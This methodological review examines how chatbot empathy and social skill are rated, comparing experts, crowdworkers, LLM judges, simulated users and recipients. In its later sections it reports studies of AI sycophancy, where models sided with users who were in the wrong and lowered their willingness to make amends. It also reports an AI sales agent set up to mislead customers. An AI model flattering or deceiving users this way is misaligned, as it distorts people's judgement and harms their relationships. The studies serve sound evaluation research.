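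The result for Empathetic Dialogues is more surprising, because its questions cover understanding of feelings, relevance and fluency, and a reply can be fluent but cold. A general impression of each conversation may have pulled the three scores together, which is the halo effect again. The formula also gives inflated values if software omits the constant term from the regression, so plain correlations between the questions would be a useful check.

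The experts' kappas for the six feelings questions were mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. This agreement shows that the experts shared a general impression of how good a reply was, but because the questions overlap, it doesn't show that they could distinguish a reply that makes someone feel accepted from one that makes them feel seen.

### Crowdworkers gave more credit

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions and agreed with them only weakly (median kappa 0.33). They matched the experts better than Gemini did only on relevance, fluency and emotional reactions. The emotional reactions question is the clearest question about warmth in any of the questionnaires, and the crowdworkers' kappa of 0.70 on it suggests that ordinary readers can recognise warmth about as well as specialists.

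Crowdworkers were much worse at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. In one Lend an Ear chat, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts judged this dismissive because it treats one person's bad experience as something that happens to everybody. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The others thought that the supporter was validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

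The researchers suspect that crowdworkers followed a rule of thumb like "it's the thought that counts" and rewarded the supporter for trying. The crowdworkers may also have put in less effort than the experts. More training and more raters don't seem to solve the problem. The crowdworkers who rated the Reddit replies had up to an hour of training, but on the fairly simple question about explorations they agreed with the experts at only 0.51, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.74 or more. On Lend an Ear, averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't bring them in line with the experts' either, as one would expect if the crowdworkers were all lenient in the same way.

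If crowdworkers reward good intentions, they might inflate their ratings less when they know that the writer is a chatbot, since many people doubt that a chatbot has any intentions. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated replies as less empathic when the replies were labelled as AI-written. In a study that compares a chatbot with people and labels the replies openly, raters could then score the people higher for good intentions without doing the same for the chatbot. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason not to assume that crowdworkers are as lenient with chatbots as they are with people.

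### Whose scores match the person in trouble?

In one dataset, crowdworkers agreed more closely than experts with the people who received the replies, which is a reason not to assume that experts are right about empathy and crowdworkers are wrong. The Perceived Empathy conversations come from Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study of feeling heard, in which the people who had described their situation also rated how the reply made them feel. The Northwestern team compared both groups of raters with these recipients on six questions. The median kappa with recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

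The researchers caution that recipients' and crowdworkers' ratings may match because both groups were generous, even if they disagreed about which replies had worked. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 and 7, at the top of the scale. They may have felt it would be rude to rate a stranger's kind reply any lower, and crowdworkers may have felt the same.

Weighted kappa can't separate these explanations, because it also drops when one rater is merely stricter, as it did for raters B and C. If three recipients rated their replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert rated the same replies 2, 3 and 4, kappa would be 0.13, almost the same as for the real experts, even though the expert put the replies in the same order. The correlation between expert and recipient ratings would show whether the experts were merely strict or had misjudged which replies helped.

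Both figures are low. Ratings with a kappa of 0.33 are weak evidence that a reply made a particular person feel understood. The *AttuneBench* pilot found that outsiders were similarly limited in guessing which replies users preferred.

There is some evidence that lay raters and expert criteria agree better on which of two conversations is more empathic than on how empathic each one is. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Lend an Ear experiment by much of the same team. In it, 968 Americans each held three chats in which they tried to support an LLM playing someone in trouble, and an LLM judge scored their messages on the six Lend an Ear behaviours. Independent raters then saw pairs of these conversations and chose the more empathic one, and their choices matched the scores. Differences in how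 generously people rate don't affect this kind of comparison.

Kumar and colleagues also found no relationship between how empathic participants considered themselves and how empathically they wrote. Many reported feeling empathy but didn't express it. Transcript ratings therefore measure a communication skill and can miss the empathy of a caring person who writes clumsily.

### LLM judges and the same three experts

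The median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts and 0.58 between one expert and another. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each expert was compared with a single colleague, while Gemini was compared with the median of three experts, which contains less noise. If two experts agree at 0.58, a fourth equally good expert should agree with the average of the other three at about 0.67. Gemini's instructions also included a guide to empathic communication and three conversations with expert scores for each collection, which the experts did not have. Gemini therefore came near the experts' level but probably did not reach it.

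The LLM's worst result was on dismissing emotions, where its kappa with the experts was 0.17. In a comparison of three LLMs with two styles of instruction, none got above 0.14 on this question. Dismissive replies may have been too rare to give a stable kappa, but the question is also hard because dismissal often sounds kind, as in "Don't worry about it," an example from the Lend an Ear instructions. This low agreement matters more than the median to a developer who uses an LLM judge to look for harmful replies.

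*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of experts had average kappas of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 on the six Lend an Ear questions. These are based on the Northwestern experts' scores for the same 50 conversations, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence of how much experts agree.

Zhan and colleagues used a different judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It scored each supportive message separately, and they compared its average score for each conversation with the experts' median. The average kappa was 0.58, ranging from 0.76 for unsolicited advice to 0.35 for dismissing emotions, which again had the lowest agreement. The examples in the judge's instructions came from Lend an Ear conversations that the experts had scored, so some of those conversations may also have been in the test.

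They then used the judge on replies by small chatbots to the same people in trouble. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, the human supporters averaged 2.90, and two versions of Qwen3 given a simple instruction to be empathic averaged 3.60 and 3.75. But the human messages averaged about 21 words, and the chatbots' averaged 70 to 75. The experts had scored only the human messages, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that it can score the chatbots' longer replies correctly. Experts would need to rate a sample of those too.

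Agreement scores also depend on how a paper calculates them. Many papers treat the experts' median as the correct answer and report F1 instead of kappa. For the question about feeling accepted, the F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16% when only the same point on the seven-point scale counted as a match. When the researchers divided the same ratings into "low" and "high", F1 ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on where they made the cut.

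### Comforting people the same way every time

Ratings of single replies can also miss a fault that builds up during a conversation. Most people would welcome one message that validates their feelings and suggests a small next step, but by the fifth such message they may suspect that nobody is listening.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often supporters repeat the same supportive moves from one message to the next. They used a list of ten moves, such as validating, questioning, paraphrasing and giving advice, and trained software to label the moves in each sentence. A move in one message came back in the next 27% of the time among human supporters, and 50% to 56% of the time among LLMs in real conversations with people seeking support. The LLMs gave advice in 64% to 89% of their messages. They asked questions in 25% to 34% of their messages, while human supporters asked questions in 42%.

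Part of the difference comes from length, because a message with more moves will overlap more with the previous one by chance. Even the simplest Qwen3 set-ups used about four and a half of the ten moves per message, while the people used about two. Zhan and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing how likely a move was when the previous message contained it and when it did not. The gap was small for people and large for LLMs. The LLMs were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer chatbots may repeat themselves less.

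Zhan and colleagues also compared repetition with users' ratings of their experience, which were available for 69 of the conversations. Users whose chatbot repeated its moves more were less willing to use it again (correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). This is weaker evidence that repetition has consequences than they suggest in calling it direct. They tested eight combinations of a repetition measure and a user rating, and only this one was significant. If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 13%. Dissatisfaction may also have caused the repetition, if unhappy users kept returning to the same complaint and got the same response.

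A rating study would benefit from a question about the whole conversation, such as whether the chatbot adapted its responses when the user's needs changed.

### People checking a simulated user's mood

Some researchers measure how the conversation affects the user's mood instead of asking raters to score empathy. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a system from Tencent in which an LLM plays the user. The LLM's character has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without hearing solutions. After each chatbot reply, the LLM works out how the character would feel and updates a mood score. The chatbot's score is the character's mood at the end of the conversation.

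Zhang and colleagues asked four people to check the simulated characters' moods at 100 randomly chosen points in the conversations. The annotators were given the same information as the simulator and decided whether the character's mood should go up or down.

| Comparison | Match |
|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 78.5% |
| SAGE with each annotator, on average | 85.3% |
| SAGE with the annotators' majority | 90.0% |

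These percentages are not corrected for chance, and there were only two possible answers. An agreement of 78.5% would be a kappa of 0.57 if annotators chose "up" half the time, but 0.33 if they chose it 80% of the time. Annotators approved SAGE's reasoning 89.5% of the time when Zhang and colleagues showed it to them and asked whether it was reasonable, but it is easier to approve an explanation than to come up with the same one independently.

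The annotators and SAGE were predicting the feelings of a fictional character, so their agreement shows only that they share an idea of how such a person would react. The annotators could also see the character's hidden intention. An observer reading a real chat doesn't know whether the user wants solutions or sympathy, and whether a reply fits often depends on this, so agreement on real transcripts would probably be lower.

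Zhang and colleagues also report that the mood scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about counselling relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. DeepSeek-V3, the LLM that played the user by default, also gave both sets of ratings. The correlations therefore show that one LLM's judgments are consistent with each other, but they are little evidence of whether people would agree.

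A better mood doesn't prove emotional awareness either, because flattery also cheers people up. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of both Northwestern studies, warns about chatbots that treat feelings as facts. His example is "Of course you feel worthless, and this proves the system is broken." That reply might improve a character's mood and score high for validating emotions, and it wouldn't lose points on any of the 21 questions for agreeing with something false.

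### Naming the emotion correctly

Tests of empathic accuracy measure how well people judge someone else's emotions, which the questionnaires leave out. A person tells a true, emotional story, others estimate what the storyteller felt, and the researchers compare the estimates with the storyteller's emotions. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students. The LLMs and some of the students received only transcripts of the recorded stories, while the other students watched the videos and could also see faces and hear voices.

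The LLMs were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions. Much of the information about what people felt was evidently in their words, and Oded and colleagues suggest that human readers may not make full use of it. Similarly, LLMs did better than human readers in the comparison of authors' and outsiders' emotion labels for social media posts.

So a chatbot with a low score for emotional awareness may have recognised the emotion but responded badly, for example by giving advice too soon. The test can't distinguish this from a failure to recognise the emotion, because the LLMs didn't have to reply to anyone. It also used whole stories that people had chosen to tell about emotional events, which contain much more evidence of emotion than a message like "fine, whatever" in the middle of a conversation about recipes.

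### Asking for each part separately

The evidence from the questionnaires suggests dividing a combined statement, like the one on emotion in the Alibaba study, by who can answer it, and using only a few questions for each part:

| Part | Question for the user | Question for observers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion | What were you feeling when you wrote this? | Which emotion, if any, does the reply name? |
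| Warmth | None needed | Does the reply express concern or compassion? |
| Fit | Did you want advice, questions, comfort or something else? | Does the reply give advice, ask a question or offer comfort? |
| Feeling understood | Did this reply make you feel understood? | None |

When rating the emotion and the fit of the reply, observers report only what is in the text, and the researcher compares their answers with the user's. If the user was angry and the reply names sadness, the reply is wrong, even if many observers found it moving. The user's answers also settle the conflict over unrequested advice, because the tips for falling asleep count as a fault only if the user didn't want them. The user should answer soon after the conversation and be able to say that they felt nothing in particular.

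Observers should also judge whether the reply agrees with a claim that the conversation gives no good reason to believe. Users are badly placed to judge this because they made the claim. Experts are the best choice for this question and for judging dismissive replies, where crowdworkers and LLM judges both did poorly.

Researchers who have only old transcripts can't ask the users anything, but they can still report how often the chatbot expressed warmth, asked questions, gave advice or talked about itself. They should leave out whether users felt understood, because the experts in the Northwestern study agreed fairly well with each other on that, yet their ratings barely matched those of the people who had received the replies.

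## From ratings to claims about social competence

Researchers working from old transcripts can report that a chatbot asked a question in 40% of its replies to upset users, and anyone can check the figure. But researchers usually also call the chatbot empathetic or socially intelligent, which implies something about how it would treat other people in other situations. Agreement among raters, however high, can't support that inference.

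### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What it says | Evidence needed besides agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | These conversations read as smooth or caring | Questions that cover the quality, a fair sample of conversations, and a check that scores don't mainly reflect something else |
| Reception | The chatbot comes across this way to users like these | Scores from the users themselves, who resemble the people in the claim |
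| Competence | The chatbot handles social situations well across people and settings | Many kinds of situation, a human standard, and other tests of the same ability |
| Benefit | Talking to it makes things go better for people | An experiment that compares it with an alternative and measures what happens afterwards |

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on scoring computer-written text, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that researchers validate the conclusion they draw from a score, not the test itself. So an average rating of 5 out of 7 can be good evidence for a claim about the rated transcripts and poor evidence for a claim about the chatbot's social competence. The paper also says that predictions of how a system will behave in the real world need their own support.

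The transcript claim needs content validity, meaning that the questions cover the quality named in the claim. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at Microsoft Research, argues that evaluating generative AI resembles the work of social scientists who measure ideas such as democracy or media bias. It distinguishes the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument (here, the questions and the raters' instructions) and the resulting scores, and says that AI researchers often skip the definition. A written definition doesn't help if the questions depart from it. Wei and colleagues defined proactivity mainly as anticipating what the user needs or where the conversation is going, but their statement for raters gave feelings, opinions and curiosity as its examples. A chatbot that warned a traveller about a cancelled train would fit the definition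 but might gain little on the statement.

The reception claim needs scores from users, and it applies only to people like them. Wallach and colleagues say researchers must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A questionnaire that works for students chatting about films may fail for widowers talking about their wives.

To claim that a chatbot is socially competent, researchers need to know whether its scores measure an ability or just a likeable style. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes two checks. Scores should correlate with measures of related abilities (convergent validity) and should not correlate with measures of unrelated things (discriminant validity). If emotional awareness scores correlate more strongly with reply length than with a test of recognising emotions, they are mislabelled.

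The claim that a chatbot benefits its users requires predictive validity, meaning evidence that scores predict something outside the study, such as whether users are less lonely a month later. But people who are already doing well may have smoother conversations, so researchers also need to randomly assign people to the chatbot or an alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three questions that need separate answers: whether the outcome measures what it is meant to, whether the AI caused the difference, and whether the result holds for other people and systems.

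Such evidence is scarce. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers. Of these, 83% reported technical performance, 30% included a human-centred evaluation, and only 15% did both.

Wei and colleagues describe social intelligence as managing social behaviour effectively and adaptively "in various interpersonal contexts", so their conclusion that the framework enhanced it is a claim about improved competence. Their evidence supports only a claim about the transcripts, because the people who had talked with the chatbot gave no scores.

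### Is a good impression already social skill?

Having certain social skills seems to be largely a matter of how other people respond to you. A host isn't charming if all her guests find her tiresome, even if she does well on an etiquette test. On this view, if users say that a chatbot's reply comforted them, their ratings are direct evidence that it comforts people well, and it would be odd to ask for a further test.

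Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues come close to this position in *In praise of empathic AI*. They ask how an AI's seemingly empathic expressions make people feel, and propose that such expressions could improve human welfare, but acknowledge serious pitfalls. In *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves cautious optimists who want the evidence to get a fair hearing before anyone raises an alarm.

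The opposing view is that a rating records an impression, and a chatbot can make a good impression for reasons unrelated to social skill. Wallach and colleagues point out that nobody can observe an abstract quality directly. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, such as ratings. A user may rate a reply highly because it was perceptive, or because it was long or took the user's side.

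The two sides partly disagree about what social skill is, so more ratings won't settle this. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 definition of social intelligence as understanding others and acting wisely in human relations. Acting wisely sometimes means telling a friend that he owes his sister an apology, which he may not enjoy hearing. If social competence includes giving such advice, a rating given right afterwards can miss that competence or even be lower because of it. Ratings are about the best evidence there is for the narrower claim that people find a chatbot pleasant company.

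People also often use the first view to justify more than it supports. It gives authority to the people who received the messages. Observers' ratings are only guesses about how the recipients reacted, and those guesses have proved weak.

### Length, polish and the halo effect

Length is the easiest influence on ratings to see. The best-known comparison of doctors and a chatbot, led by John Ayers, used 195 replies by physicians on a Reddit forum and ChatGPT's replies to the same kind of question. Quartz (2026) reports that health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and attributes the chatbot's advantage to the length of its replies.

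Raters may be right to score a chatbot's longer reply as more empathetic. A physician who types one line between appointments may leave out any sympathy, which is a real loss to the patient. But a reader of "the chatbot is more empathetic" will probably imagine a difference in understanding rather than in time spent typing. Researchers could test this by asking both physicians and chatbots for replies of about 100 words. If the gap in ratings disappears, the chatbot's advantage came from writing more, which is easier to copy than better understanding.

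A halo effect is harder to detect because it can look like good news. Suppose that raters score flow and emotional awareness for a hundred conversations and the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.70. That seems to leave room for two separate qualities. But random errors weaken correlations, and the usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

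If average ratings for flow and emotional awareness correlate at 0.70 and each has a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. Apart from noise, the raters put the conversations in nearly the same order on both scales. A paper that reports one success in flow and another in emotional awareness would be reporting the same finding twice. The experts' scores for empathy overlapped in a similar way.

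A high correlation might also be genuine, since a chatbot that follows a conversation closely should be better able to notice feelings. Researchers can tell the difference by changing one quality on purpose. For example, they could add a contradiction about where the user lives to each of twenty transcripts, without changing any reply to a feeling. If scores for emotional awareness fall too, raters are letting the contradiction affect their judgement of an unrelated quality. Having different people score the two qualities also prevents a single rater's mood from linking them, though it can't remove a first impression that all raters share.

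### Flattery, ratings and what users do next

Flattery is the hardest case for ratings because it can raise a user's opinion of the chatbot while making the advice worse. Researchers call excessive agreement and praise from an AI sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven LLMs affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

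In their live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions in the conflict as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Flattering version compared with the critical one |
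|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 points higher (9%) |
| Would use it again for similar questions | 0.61 points higher (13%) |
| Belief that one was in the right | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise or change. They didn't seem to notice its slant, since they described both chatbots as fair or objective about equally often. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same general result from three experiments with 2,405 people.

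The design limits what this shows about ordinary chatbots. The flattering chatbot was compared with one told to disapprove, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves than they should. The experiment had no group that skipped the chat, so it can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict than they would have been without it. It also measured willingness to apologise rather than actual apologies, and in some of these conflicts the participant may have had nothing to apologise for. Still, the result is enough to reject the assumption that conversations with higher ratings are better for the user.

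Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found something quite different in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how to update a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others decided after talking with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic.

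The ordinary chatbot did flatter users, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann think users got useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its bias.

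The extra-sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, and users rated it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this last difference was weak (p < 0.10).

The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred approval to disapproval, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's they preferred a moderately flattering chatbot to a very flattering one. Users may like some validation but find a lot of it cloying or useless. The topics also differ, and somebody who has quarrelled with a sister wants to be in the right in a way that somebody choosing between shares and bonds does not.

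The link between ratings and outcomes can change direction. In the quarrels, the better-liked chatbot had the worse effect on willingness to make up, while in the decisions, the better-liked one did more to move people away from their first leaning. Researchers can't tell from ratings alone which case applies, so to claim a benefit they have to measure the outcome.

### Understanding people is not the same as answering them well

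Social competence requires working out what someone means and then saying something suitable. *SI-Bench* scores these two skills separately. Huang, Zhao and Gao, who work at Hello Group, collected 2,221 real conversations between pairs of people on a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation stops at a message that is hard to answer, such as sarcasm, a brush-off, or a question meant to test how serious the recipient is. The LLM has to explain the sender's motive, its cause and the feeling behind the message, choose an aim and a strategy, and write the next reply.

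Three graduate students scored the work of eight LLMs on 312 of the conversations, giving 0, 5 or 10 for each part. A psychology graduate student did the same task to provide a human standard. These are some of the averages, with replies written without any reasoning first:

| | The other person's motive | The other person's feelings | Strategy | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 9.06 | 6.99 | 5.94 |
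| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 8.95 | 6.80 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 7.65 | 7.06 | 4.54 |
| Psychology graduate | 5.68 | 6.99 | 7.11 | 6.40 |

The best models explained what the other person wanted and felt much better than the student did, but none wrote better replies than the student. Huang, Zhao and Gao call this a gap between thought and action. Similarly, in *AttuneBench*, the best LLM at one way of reading a user was often mediocre at another. A single score for social intelligence would not show these differences.

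Both halves of the result are uncertain. The models wrote longer and more varied analyses than the student, and the scoring rules gave full marks only for "deep insight", so part of the models' lead probably came from writing more thoroughly. On the replies, Gemini trailed by only 0.46 points out of 10, and the human standard was a single student, so a different student could have changed who came first. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

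The annotators' alpha was 0.71, which is high for judgements like these, but they were applying a particular idea of a good reply. To get 10, a reply had to guide the conversation actively and convey "social value and personal charisma". A polite, fluent reply that merely avoided trouble got 5. This scale may suit people trying to impress each other on an app. A grieving user might well prefer the reply that got 5, so consistent scoring doesn't show that the scale works for emotional support.

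In the same study, whether a reasoning step appeared to help depended on how the researchers counted the annotators' judgments. When annotators compared replies written with and without a reasoning step, the version without it won more than half of the comparisons for every LLM. Yet for three of the eight LLMs, including GPT-4o, the version with reasoning had the higher average score, even though the same annotators were judging the same replies.

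### Reaching a goal and showing skill on the way

*SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores the choices LLMs make instead of collecting ratings of impressions. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories, each about a main character with a goal. In one, a boy cornered by bullies in a school toilet wants to get out of the situation safely. At each turning point, the LLM picks one of two or three things the character could say, and the story continues to an ending that the writers have marked as success or failure. A separate multiple-choice test asks which line shows a particular ability, such as persuasion or keeping calm.

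Twenty graduate students took the tests too. On the Chinese versions, the average student reached the goal in 62% of stories, and the best of 19 LLMs did so in 47%. On the test of separate abilities, the average student scored 80% and the best LLM 78%. The best LLMs were nearly as good as the students at recognising a skilful line, but much worse at choosing a series of lines that reached the goal. With only the ability test, the researchers would have concluded that LLMs had almost caught up. These too are older models, the newest from early 2025.

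This was partly because the models were too nice. Zhou and colleagues looked at stories where the students succeeded and the LLMs failed, and labelled each chosen line as emotionally positive, neutral or negative. The students chose positive lines 38% of the time, GPT-4o 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 65%. Because the sample included only these stories, the figures probably exaggerate the usual difference. But they show how friendliness can lead to a bad result, and raters who read only the friendly lines would probably have liked them.

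Tests with marked endings also have a weakness, because an LLM succeeds by agreeing with the screenwriters about what would happen next. In the bullying story, calmly threatening to call a teacher leads to a beating, while handing over all the money lets the boy escape for a while. Other writers might have reversed these outcomes. Zhou and colleagues' test measures whether an LLM shares a plausible picture of how people react, which is useful alongside ratings but can't replace real people's reactions.

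### Simulated users and real ones

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have one LLM play the user and another score the conversation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by running the same study with 2,000 simulated conversations and with 290 people talking to an AI. In two of the five situations, a job candidate negotiated pay and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a motive to hide something. For example, it played a sales agent who knew that a product might not suit the customer.

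The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, understanding of the user's thoughts, and transparency, meaning whether it showed the user some of its reasoning. The results of the simulated negotiations depended mostly on the simulated user's personality, but with real people they depended mostly on the AI's behavior, especially its transparency. The simulations alone would therefore have understated how much the AI's behavior matters.

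Sometimes the direction of the effect also changed. With the sales agent, showing the AI's reasoning lowered an LLM judge's truthfulness scores in simulations but raised them in conversations with real people. Those people, however, thought the AI was less truthful when they could see its reasoning. Perhaps the judge gave credit for openness, while the users had just read the AI's reasons for misleading them. In the lower-stakes negotiation, transparency raised the points scored but lowered users' sense of having achieved their goals. In another situation, making the AI warmer improved the judge's scores, but users rated it as less truthful.

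The details are uncertain. Each of the 25 combinations of situation and AI version had only about twelve participants. The method estimates which factors influence which results, but doesn't test whether each link is statistically significant. And 265 of the 290 participants counted as agreeable, so the study provides little evidence about how disagreeable people would behave. Even so, the differences between simulated and real users were large enough that claims about how people respond to a chatbot should be based on real users. Simulations can help find faults cheaply before real users are involved.

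### Comparing chatbots with people

In several experiments, third parties judged replies to short emotional passages and rated those written by an LLM as more compassionate than those written by people. Some commentators have concluded that AI is better at empathy. In March 2026, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, criticised this inference in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026), published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. He doesn't dispute that the AI's replies are often rated higher, but argues that this has an ordinary explanation.

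Thornton compares an LLM's comforting replies to the wisdom of the crowd. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight in 1906, individual guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight. Similarly, an LLM has learned from a huge number of people comforting one another, and its reply resembles an average of what they would say, without the clumsy parts. Thornton calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

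The analogy explains a good deal, including why a chatbot's comforting messages can be so alike, but it leaves out a step in how developers make chatbots. As Cheng and colleagues note, developers also train LLMs to satisfy users in the moment, so replies may please raters because developers selected for that. Researchers could test Thornton's account by comparing the AI with the best tenth of human replies as well as the average one, since an average of many guesses beats most individual guessers but not necessarily the best of them.

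The choice of human comparison group matters because a stranger paid to write three sentences, a friend, a counsellor and a tired physician would set very different standards. The students in *SOCIALEVAL* also varied greatly. The best student had a perfect score for reaching the goal, while the average student failed in more than a third of the stories. Researchers who claim that a chatbot is "better than humans" need to specify which humans they mean, how much time those people had, and whether they were trying.

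Researchers also need to check that a rating means the same thing for people and chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a measure valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another. Raters may give a person 5 out of 7 for caring because they assume some feeling behind the words, and give a chatbot the same 5 for choosing the words well. Mark Davis, a psychologist quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, raises a related problem with the word "empathy", which can mean understanding someone's point of view, sharing the feeling, or wanting to help. He asks researchers who say that AI provides empathy to specify which they mean.

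Even a fair comparison of replies doesn't predict whether people will choose a chatbot or a person. In *The AI Empathy Paradox* (Wenger and colleagues), participants rated the AI's replies higher but still chose a person 57% to 62% of the time. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent studies, finds the same preference for human empathy. People's choices are therefore better evidence than their ratings for a claim that they will turn to the chatbot.

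### Varied situations, repeated contact and outcomes

A human comparison group lets readers interpret a score, but a claim about social competence also requires varied situations. Twenty friendly chats about hobbies are not varied enough. In *SI-Bench*, the models' explanations were strongest when one person openly challenged another, for example by doubting what they had said about themselves, and weakest with euphemism, ambiguity, sarcasm and vagueness. A study made up of direct questions would therefore overestimate the models. Researchers should choose the situations in advance and include some in which the pleasant reply is wrong, such as a user who wants support for reading a partner's messages. A chatbot that handles nine situations well but humiliates people in the tenth isn't socially competent, so researchers should report the worst results as well as the average.

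Repeated contact can change both the chatbot's behaviour and the user's reaction to it. Quartz points out that in the comparison with physicians, the chatbot never had to follow up, build trust over weeks, or say something the patient didn't want to hear. Raters in *ProactBench* preferred a reply with a useful suggestion, but each rater saw it only once. Users may also get better at handling a chatbot's faults. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after its advice than less frequent users did. But this compares different people, and those who weigh advice sensibly may also use AI more. Following the same users for two months would show whether experience causes the difference.

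Ratings collected after one conversation also can't confirm or rule out harms that might develop over time. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that people who always take their troubles to an AI won't learn to cope or to lean on others. Thornton worries that constant agreement could draw people away from friends who argue back.

Outcome measures are noisy too, so they need as much care as ratings. For example, researchers might want to know whether scores for emotional awareness predict how lonely users feel a month later. If one rater scores each conversation with a reliability of 0.33, and the loneliness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.33 × 0.80), or 0.51, even if emotional awareness determined loneliness completely. With three raters per conversation, the reliability of the scores rises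 to 0.60 and the limit rises to 0.69. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the scores are unrelated to loneliness or only that the study had too few raters.

The best outcome to measure depends on the quality being rated. For flow, researchers could count how often users had to repeat or correct themselves and check whether they finished what they came to do. For proactivity, they could check a week later whether users had acted on a suggestion and were glad they did, or had switched suggestions off. For emotional awareness, they could ask after a few days whether the user still felt understood and whether the problem had changed. In each case, researchers should randomly assign some people to another chatbot, a person or no conversation, since many bad moods and quarrels get better without help.

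Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as better. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, which it usually is, but not for a user whose partner is abusive. Thornton goes further, comparing AI empathy to a placebo and suggesting that even clear benefits may not justify using it, much as doctors hesitate to prescribe a sugar pill that makes patients feel better. An experiment can show that users felt less distressed a month after talking to a chatbot, but readers who accept that result may still disagree about whether the users should have been talking to one.
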